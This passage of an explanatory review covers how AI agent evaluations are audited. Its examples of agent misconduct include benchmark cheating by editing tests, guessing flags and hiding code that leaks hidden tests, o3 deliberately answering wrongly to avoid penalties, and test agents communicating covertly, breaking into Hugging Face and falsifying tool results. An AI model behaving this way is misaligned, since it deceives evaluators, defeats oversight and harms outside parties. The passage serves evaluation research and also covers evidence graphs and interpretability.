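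On Cybench, CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by using a solution published online, and one in which o3 did. Another benchmark, CVE-Bench, asks agents to exploit a particular security flaw. In one task, exploiting the flaw was supposed to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with endless random data, and the grader passed the attempt because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

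Successful cheating was fairly rare, accounting for at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, agents passed by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. People confirmed every case, so false alarms are unlikely, but the search may have missed others.

Some models cheated more than others, which the averages don't show. The search covered five models on SWE-bench Verified and found five cases of gaming the tests, all by o4-mini. Those cases made up 1% of its 498 tasks, and a difference of one percentage point can change the order of two closely ranked models.

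Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess the flag in at least one task, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. These attempts don't inflate a score, but they show what agents may do when an evaluator leaves a loophole open.

### Scores that were too low

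Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which a fault in the set-up made an agent seem less capable than it was. Researchers raised one cybersecurity score by 10% by installing misssoftware packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, overly strict grading of numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A model can also lower its own score. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found cases in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately answered science questions wrongly because it expected to be penalised for doing well.

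SWE-bench Verified has errors that can make scores too high or too low. It contains 500 problems from real Python projects, and an agent solves a problem if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

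The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, since the engineers didn't audit the other 362 problems.

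If nobody could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest score an agent could earn by skill alone would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only about three points for improvement. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it, so the model had evidently learned the project's history in training.

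OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, trying different prompts for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original repairs or exact details of the problem descriptions for at least some tasks. A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore omits some correct repairs that the tests rejected and includes some repairs that the model partly remembered. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. (Even a sound test wouldn't settle whether a project's maintainers would accept the repair, which takes their own review.)

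### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had only a small effect on most of the scores that CAISI examined. But in June 2026, cheating made one of the best-known measures of AI progress unusable for a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

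METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In its intermediate submissions for some tasks, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
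|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs can produce different results depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts eight tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 8, or 38%, and its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. Leaving out the three cheating attempts gives 3 out of 5, or 60%, and counting them as successes gives 6 out of 8, or 75%. Either rate would put the time horizon above 16 hours.

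The estimate for a capable model depends heavily on a few long tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

Evaluators who count cheating as failure assume that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is too harsh if it cheated only to save effort. If they leave the runs out, they assume that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. That is probably too generous, since a model has more reason to cheat when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to pass by any means, which may be worth knowing, but not its ability to do the work.

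Someone first has to decide which runs involved cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. Reading a file found in the working folder might be resourceful or dishonest, depending on the agent's instructions. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Undetected cheating would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high.

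Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is more than 20 times as long. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

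### The Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 execution records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for another way to pass. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records,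 and about 7% of the records contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of falsification, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### Cost, fallible judges and better benchmarks

Reading records can be expensive. The Hugging Face investigation took six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 of computing credits, because many of the records were millions of tokens long. Few audits need that much, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that auditing usually costs less than running more tests, since a judge reads each record only a few times, while an agent has to process its growing history at every step.

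More runs would not fix an invalid score. If a τ-Bench task has the wrong answer key, running it another hundred times only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Auditors don't have to read every record. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking first at successes that took suspiciously few steps and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Such a sample is good for finding faults, but it can't show how common they are.

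A more serious objection is that the models used as judges make mistakes too. If evaluators can't trust an agent's score without an audit, it isn't obvious why they should trust the model that does the audit. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a record is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This seems true of plain refusals, but the judges raised many false alarms on τ-Bench Airline, which suggests that it is less true of faults that require interpretation.

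An unreliable judge can still produce a useful count if people have measured its errors. The number of real cases is approximately

N = flagged cases × precision / recall

If a judge flags 200 records with a precision of 70% and a recall of 80%, the estimated number of records that have the problem is 200 × 0.7 / 0.8, or 175. This calculation works only if people have labelled a sample of similar records, so human checking removes the need for an endless series of judges, each checking the one before.

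The Hugging Face investigation involved too much material for people to check thoroughly, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of records, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. The broad findings about scale and communication are easier to trust than the detailed findings about motive, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that sent them.

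The history of SWE-bench suggests that building better benchmarks, which some critics would prefer, does not make audits unnecessary. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair an earlier benchmark, and three experts had independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems from which OpenAI chose the final 500. The later audit still found about 82 seriously flawed problems. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then estimated after another audit that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

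Good design can still prevent known kinds of cheating with less effort than an auditor needs to detect them. Restoring the original tests before grading defeated every attempt to edit them that CAISI found, without anyone having to read a record. But designers can close only the loopholes they know about, and reading records is one of the main ways to find the others. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed several loopholes that let agents pass without exploiting the intended flaw, and CAISI plans to adopt their changes.

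## Measuring how research agents handle evidence

An agent can follow every rule of a test and still do poor research. It may run an experiment and never use the result, or keep an explanation that its own data contradict. A person could spot these faults by reading the agents' records, but the records are too long and numerous for people to read them all. Two studies from 2026 therefore used language models to turn the records into diagrams, so that a program could count the faults.

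### Turning a record into a graph

In an *evidence graph*, each point, or *node*, stands for one thing the agent stated, did or found, such as a hypothesis, a test or a result. Arrows between the nodes, called *edges*, show how they are related, such as a test addressing a hypothesis or a result contradicting one.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe an agent that had to identify a molecule from its spectra. These measurements indicate, among other things, how many hydrogen atoms each part of the molecule contains. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the last part of its graph has five main nodes:

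- Hypothesis: the molecule is a certain isopropyl ester.
- Test: simulate the spectrum of that ester.
- Result: the simulation has a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum has one from three.
- Judgement: "So this isn't isopropyl ester."
- Final answer: the isopropyl ester.

An edge marked "contradicts" runs from the judgement back to the hypothesis. In careful research, another edge would lead from that hypothesis to a revised one, but the agent never proposed a revision. It wrote that simulations can have errors and submitted the answer it had just rejected.

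A program can search any number of graphs for this pattern. It can also look for untested claims, which are hypotheses with no edge to a test, and for ignored evidence, which counts as any result with no edge to a later judgement or hypothesis.

### Ignored evidence and untested claims

For their April 2026 study, Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times. They used GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public. Each model ran in two scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and actions as a single stream of text. In the other, it calls tools through a structured interface.

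The tasks came from eight scientific domains. Four involved workflows with a known route to the answer, such as simulating a material. Three required the agent to infer something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between. Agents did best on the workflows. On the hardest versions of the molecule and ion tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

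To study the agents' behaviour, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 626 of the ReAct records into graphs. The percentages below describe this sample, not all 25,000 runs.

| Pattern in the graph | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent ignored evidence | 68% |
| The agent left a claim untested | 53% |
| Contrary evidence led the agent to a new hypothesis | 26% |
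| The agent checked one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these agents carry out scientific work without reasoning scientifically, so the process can't justify the knowledge it produces. The isopropyl ester example supports part of this conclusion, but several of the percentages are weaker evidence against the agents than they seem.

The 26% is the share of all records in which an agent revised a refuted hypothesis, not the share of refuted hypotheses that agents revised. If an agent's first hypothesis was right, it had nothing to revise, but its record still counts towards the other 74%. The same applies to the 71% of records with no updated belief.

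The 68% figure has a different problem, because one ignored result is enough to put a record in that group. If an agent has a 10% chance of overlooking each result, a record with five results has a 41% chance of containing at least one ignored result (1 − 0.9⁵), and a record with 20 results has an 88% chance. Agents that gather more evidence will therefore tend to look worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its records, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

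Ignored evidence was also most common where agents did best. It appeared in 82% of records from the workflow domains, 66% from synthesis planning and 60% from the domains with something hidden. This is likely because the annotation rules count every tool response as evidence. If a tool returns a message that it has saved a file and the agent moves on without comment, the graph contains an unused result, even though the agent did nothing wrong. Simulations that follow a fixed procedure produce many such messages. The 82% figure is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, and some of the 60% probably has the same harmless cause.

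Ignored evidence and untested claims are both identified by a missing edge, so both measures are sensitive to anything that Claude left out. Claude was instructed to omit an edge whenever it was uncertain. It also read the records in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss that the agent used a result much later. Three experts checked the graphs of 25 records and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels. However, they appear to have judged the nodes and edges that Claude had drawn, so their agreement is much better evidence that those were right than that no others were missing.

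Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models under study. Its records had the highest rate of revision after contrary evidence, 41% compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. This may be a real difference, or Claude may find it easier to follow reasoning in its own style. An annotator from another company would help to settle it. (The study's appendix also mentions revision rates of 4% and 1% for Claude and GPT-4o. The higher figures fit the overall 26%, so the lower ones are probably a mistake.)

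The finding on untested claims is somewhat more reliable. Untested claims appeared in 63% of records from the domains with something hidden, where testing matters most, and a routine tool message can't produce one. The finding still depends on missing edges and on older models.

### How much depends on the model

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what determines whether a run succeeds. They gave each model questions on the facts and the reasoning that each domain requires. A statistical method called item response theory then turned the answers into estimates of the model's knowledge K and reasoning ability R in that domain. In simplified form, their formula for the probability p of success is

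log(p / (1 − p)) = β + aK + bR + (scaffold) + (task)

where β is a constant and the weights a and b can differ between domains. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in success each term accounts for. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and the scope of the problem for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The study's abstract assigns the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, but the figure belongs to estimated reasoning ability. With knowledge included, the model's share was 45.2%.

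Even "reasoning ability" may be too specific a name for it. With only three models, each domain has only three values of R, so it is hard to separate reasoning from other differences between the models. For example, GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses, such as tool calls with invalid syntax, in 41% of its records, compared with 0.5% for Claude. A model that often fails to call its tools will do badly even if it reasons well.

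The share for scaffolds is also tiny partly because the two scaffolds compared were so similar. Both were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model wrote its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The 1.5% is therefore good evidence that the choice between these two scaffolds hardly matters, but not that scaffolds hardly matter in general.

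### Starting from someone else's work

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of the record of an earlier run, which had succeeded in some trials and failed in others, and let them continue from there. The partial record contained either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The researchers used tasks on which agents succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. They repeated every tool call in the partial record so that the new agent inherited the real state of the experiment as well as the text.

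In a workflow domain where agents built a model to predict material properties, giving them one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise the success rate. In the domains with a hidden structure and in synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run.

The study's abstract says that the faulty reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful records. But this experiment measured success, which went up. It is also unclear how much the first two steps of an investigation should help. If they consist of asking which reagents are available, the record saves the next agent only those two questions. And a record that stops one step before the end may contain the answer.

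When agents took over near the end of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less in the domains with a hidden structure but stayed at 40% or more in the materials workflow. This suggests that agents rarely abandon a wrong line of reasoning once they have seen it, which fits the case of the isopropyl ester. But the ion task gives each agent a limited volume of solution, and the failed run may have used up most of it, which could explain part of the drop.

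### Open-Endedness Bench

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, count differently. Their method, published in October 2026, doesn't use the task's outcome score or a reference answer. It turns a record into scores in four steps:

1. A program converts the record into a standard format and marks which steps act on the system under study. A separate file lists the rules of the task.
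2. An LLM judge reads five steps at a time and writes *cards*. Some describe actions, such as checking an expectation or changing a design. Others describe statements, such as a belief, a prediction or an untested assumption. Each card must quote its source, and a program discards any card whose quotation doesn't match the record exactly.
3. The judge answers closed questions about the cards, such as whether a check tests a particular prediction. It answers each question three times, independently, and the majority decides.
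4. A program assembles the graph and calculates the scores without further help from the judge.

Only a result from an action the agent carried out can support or refute a statement. If an agent designing a chip writes that a larger cache made the chip faster, that statement is only a belief until the record contains a run with the larger cache and a result that supports it. This makes it harder for an agent to score well just by writing like a scientist.

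Most of the scores use one formula:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

Each time evidence contradicts an idea, for instance, the agent has an opportunity to repair the idea or explain why it failed. This avoids the problem with the 26%, because an agent that never met contrary evidence gets no score instead of a bad one. A measure with fewer than five opportunities doesn't count either.

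The experiment score is the average of two such fractions. The first is the share of checks whose result changed the standing of something the agent had stated, either by settling it for the first time or by reversing an earlier result. The second is the share of experiments whose result the agent read and judged, without later withdrawing the result as a mistake. In one run, 33 of 59 checks and 30 of 62 experiments qualified:

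½ × (33/59 + 30/62) = ½ × (0.559 + 0.484) = 0.52

In the same run, evidence contradicted three of the agent's ideas, and the agent dealt with all three. Three opportunities are too few to treat this as a perfect score for revision.

The experiment score counts a check that confirms a known result as a missed opportunity, so an agent that repeats an experiment to make sure of the result gets a lower score. This seems mistaken because, although repetition is often wasteful, a careful researcher would repeat an experiment when results are noisy.

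### Improvements that were not real

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs. In 91, agents had ten hours to train a small language model for a particular test (PostTrainBench). In 20, they improved the design of a chip (Chip-Bench), and in eight they tried to beat a speed record for training a language model. The agents used newer models than those in the April study, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

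The chip and speed-record benchmarks log the true result of experiments, so the researchers could compare 460 of these results with how the agents interpreted them. The table gives the share of experiments that actually beat the run's best result so far.

| The agent's verdict | Speed record | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

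Of the improvements that agents claimed, only 16% to 29% were real. On the speed-record task, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was still far more likely to be one than an experiment it dismissed. On chip design, experiments that agents claimed as improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than those they made no claim about.

Noise explains much of this on the speed-record task, where repeating the same experiment changed the result by more than most of the agents' ideas did. An agent that runs each idea once will see many "improvements" that are only luck. The definition of an improvement may explain some of the rest, since an agent might reasonably use the word for a result that beats its previous attempt but not the run's best. Whatever the cause, 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments (60%) on the speed-record task built on an improvement that wasn't real.

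This is stronger evidence of poor research than the 68% from the April study, because the researchers could compare each claim with a true result instead of relying on a missing edge.

### Finding the runs that cheated

Open-Endedness Bench also scores whether an agent manipulated its evaluation. The judge compares the agent's actions with the rules of the task and with general rules, such as not training on test questions. With k violations, the score is 1/(1 + k), so one violation halves it. If the number of violations were divided by the number of actions, a single serious violation would barely affect the score of a long run.

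PostTrainBench's own auditors had ruled on 90 of the runs, which allowed an independent check of the method. They found cheating in 11 runs, and the method flagged 10 of them. It missed the other because the record didn't include the program that prepared the training data.

The method's counts for the six tasks add up to 23 flagged runs, so it also flagged at least 12 that the auditors had cleared. Measured against the auditors' rulings, its recall is 91% but its precision is at most 45%. Some of the extra flags may be correct, because the auditors ruled only on test questions in the training data and on forbidden models, while the method also counts subtler faults, such as repeating the same recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best result. Anyone using it to look for cheating will probably still need to check many flags by hand.

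### New ideas late in a run

Shi and colleagues then looked for habits that distinguish good runs from bad ones. The number of steps made no difference. The best predictor was the number of ideas the agent first tested in the second half of the run. Its rank correlation with the outcome was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. On nine of ten tasks, the best run had more of these late ideas than the worst run.

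This might help because, in the chip runs, fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of experiments but produced only 10% of the total improvement. Agents also had time to try more, since the median chip run stopped after using 19% of its time.

But success could also cause late exploration. An agent with a working program by the halfway point can try new ideas, while one with a broken program has to spend its time on repairs. The researchers also chose this habit from several candidates because it separated good runs from bad ones most strongly, and a habit chosen that way usually looks more predictive than it is. When the same model attempted the same task twice, the run with more late ideas scored higher in 11 of 16 pairs. Chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in ten. An experiment that prompted some agents to explore late and left others alone would be more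 convincing.

### Reasoning that never reaches the record

Some models do part of their reasoning in text that the developer doesn't release, so the execution record doesn't include it. If an agent runs 40 experiments and interprets all of them, but the record contains its conclusions about only ten, the second half of its experiment score would be 25% when the true figure is 100%.

The evidence and revision scores, by contrast, are based on opportunities found in what the agent wrote, so a missing account leaves fewer opportunities and often no score at all. On PostTrainBench, for example, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 for experiments, the lowest of six models, and 0.78 for evidence, the highest. None of its 12 runs had enough material for a revision score. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish reasoning that the agent didn't write down from reasoning that never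 took place, so the low experiments score doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is bad at experiments.

The same gap may affect the study's description of each model's research style. The study reports that the two Claude models almost never stated a hypothesis before testing it (2% and 3% of the time), while GPT-5.5 did so 43% of the time. This difference could equally come from the models' habits or from what reached the record. Even a complete written account may not faithfully describe what drove the agent's choices.

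The choice of judge also affects the scores. When the same judge scored a record twice, the median difference was only 0.04, but when a different judge scored a small set of chip-design records, the evidence score changed by 0.16 on average. That is about as large as the average difference on PostTrainBench between agents running on different models, which was 0.15, so small gaps between models on the evidence score mean very little.

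### What the two studies agree on

Neither study gives a trustworthy rate at which agents ignore evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues count records with at least one lapse, while Shi and colleagues count opportunities, so their percentages aren't comparable. On PostTrainBench, agents reached a lasting verdict on only 37% of their experiments. This result, from newer models, looks similar to the April finding, but missing reasoning could account for some of it.

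Both studies also find that an agent's behavior depends more on the model than on the task. In the April study, agents showed much the same patterns whether they were following a recipe or investigating something unknown. Shi and colleagues measured six traits of research style and found that the model explained a median of 43% of the variation between runs, compared with 7% for the task. However, all six tasks in that comparison involved training the same small language model for different tests, so agents had little reason to change their style. The April study is better evidence because its domains varied widely.

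The two studies are most convincing where they can compare what an agent wrote with something outside the writing. For example, one agent submitted the isopropyl ester after rejecting it, and most of the improvements agents claimed on the speed-record task didn't exist. In both studies, a missing edge is weaker evidence.

### Making agents record their beliefs

If agents neglect evidence, engineers could build a scaffold that forces them to keep track of it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) proposes one. The agent must enter each hypothesis in a register with the probability it assigns, and it can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported only when the probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only when it is 0.2 or less.

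The researchers compared this agent with one that could plan but had no register. Each agent ran three times on GPT-5.5 and had to explain which crystal structures a simulation program predicts for a family of compounds. The agent without a register spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the register went through the full cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and revision.

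The comparison shows that GPT-5.5 can follow the protocol, but it didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show that the protocol leads to better answers. The setup also explains part of the difference in belief updates, since only one agent had a tool for recording them.

The agent chooses its own probabilities, and nothing checks that they fit the evidence. In one case, the agent lowered a hypothesis's probability from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, that change is right only if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. The agent has to give a reason for the new number, but it doesn't have to estimate that ratio.

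A register may also make a weak test look rigorous. Across three research questions, evidence overturned several hypotheses that started near 0.5, but none that started above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been right about those or may not have tested them hard enough. Hypotheses the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. Weaker models also used the register less. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses but attached no evidence to them.

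A paper from November 2026 did measure accuracy. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built a scaffold called EpiCompass that keeps a tree of hypotheses. It has three main parts:

- After each experiment, the agent compares every hypothesis with all the results so far and updates its beliefs.
- When it needs a new hypothesis, it proposes four and chooses one, considering both the evidence and whether the idea opens a new direction.
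- Before it submits an answer, it has to review the whole tree.

The researchers tested EpiCompass on problems where the agent has to find a hidden law by experiment. NewtonBench uses altered laws of physics, and ActiveSciBench-Chem uses the rates of chemical reactions. The table shows the percentage of laws that agents identified correctly when every scaffold had the same limit on experiments. The third column shows the better of two other scaffolds, one that chooses among several hypotheses and one that tries to refute the current hypothesis.

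| Model and benchmark | ReAct | Better alternative | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, physics | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, physics | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, physics | 66.5 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chemistry | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, chemistry | 87.7 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, chemistry | 69.1 | 70.4 | 85.2 |

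EpiCompass did best in every row, leading the next-best scaffold by about 2 to 15 points. These gains came from a scaffold designed to improve reasoning, with the same model, so they count against the claim by Ríos-García and colleagues that scaffolds alone cannot repair the way agents reason.

It is less certain that the gain came from keeping track of beliefs. Yu and colleagues removed the parts one after another, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On physics, the score fell by 3.2 points without the belief updates, another 3.1 without the final review, and another 6.8 without the choice among hypotheses, so about half of the gain came from considering more ideas. On chemistry, the belief updates accounted for 11.1 of the 14.8 points and the choice among hypotheses for none. The order of removal can affect these numbers, but the belief updates seem to have helped on both benchmarks.

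Extra computation probably doesn't fully explain EpiCompass's results. On physics, the scaffold that chooses among several hypotheses used about twice as many recorded tokens per task as EpiCompass but scored 49.9%, compared with EpiCompass's 60.9%. The researchers describe this comparison as preliminary.

The records also changed as expected. Across 243 physics runs, the share in which an agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% with ReAct to 9.5% with EpiCompass. The share containing a claim that the agent's own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

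Better predictions did not always come with better explanations. On DiscoverPhysics, a third benchmark, agents predict how objects move in an invented world and explain its laws in words. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass's prediction error was a tenth of ReAct's, but its explanations scored lower (0.506 versus 0.539).

All three benchmarks suit this kind of scaffold unusually well because each hypothesis is a formula or program that the agent can run against every earlier experiment to see where it fails. An agent investigating why the fish in a lake died can't do that with the hypothesis that copper killed them. It has to judge whether a low copper reading from one corner of the lake counts against the hypothesis, and if it judges badly, it will record the wrong verdict in its tree.

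Protocols like these also affect the measurements. An agent that has to write a verdict after every experiment will get a higher experiment score on Open-Endedness Bench, even if it was already reaching the same verdicts without recording them. A fair comparison of two models' research habits requires both to use the same protocol.

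## Looking inside the network

An agent's record contains only what its model wrote, did and read, and most of the model's work leaves no text behind. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model like Claude performs billions of computations for every word it writes. Developers can save the results of all these computations, but it is hard to work out what they mean. *Interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's internal computation in terms people can understand.

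### Information in a network and its use

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called *activations*. A single activation rarely corresponds to a single concept, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 6. A *circuit* is a group of components that work together to produce a result.

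A *probe* is a simple program that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers but never carries. Its activations have to contain both units digits, so a probe could learn to calculate whether the digits add up to ten or more, even though the network never uses this information. An evaluator could then mistake the probe's calculation for the network's.

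Showing that a network uses information requires an *intervention*, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered Sacramento. A model that had merely stored the sentence about Dallas would have kept saying Austin. (It also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was working alongside the two-step route.)

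Interventions can also mislead, because they may push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. In another experiment, the researchers changed a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym by setting the synonym features to six times their usual strength.

### Addition modulo 113

The most complete explanations come from very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised those, but began to get nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed success is known as *grokking*.

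The researchers found that the network adds by combining rotations:

1. It turns the first number, a, into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two points using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
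3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50, the answer 37 gives an angle of 113w, which is k turns, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

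These formulas could still describe a pattern in the activations that the network doesn't rely on. Nanda and colleagues tested this by *ablation*, removing part of the computation and measuring the effect on the network's *loss*, a penalty that is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

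They also tested the ten directions in the activations that, according to their account, carry the sine and cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. The explanation therefore correctly predicted which parts of the activations were necessary and which could be removed. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe.

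Understanding the circuit also let the researchers see progress that didn't show up in the score. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the circuit was steadily forming while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. The score jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers. But the researchers had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to track, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

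*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network uses trigonometric identities in a similar way. But an explanation of one network may not hold for another trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

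A network can also look more complicated than it is because researchers are using the wrong tool. When networks multiplied modulo a prime, they seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple pattern after switching to a transform suited to multiplication. The network multiplies numbers by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5.

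### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

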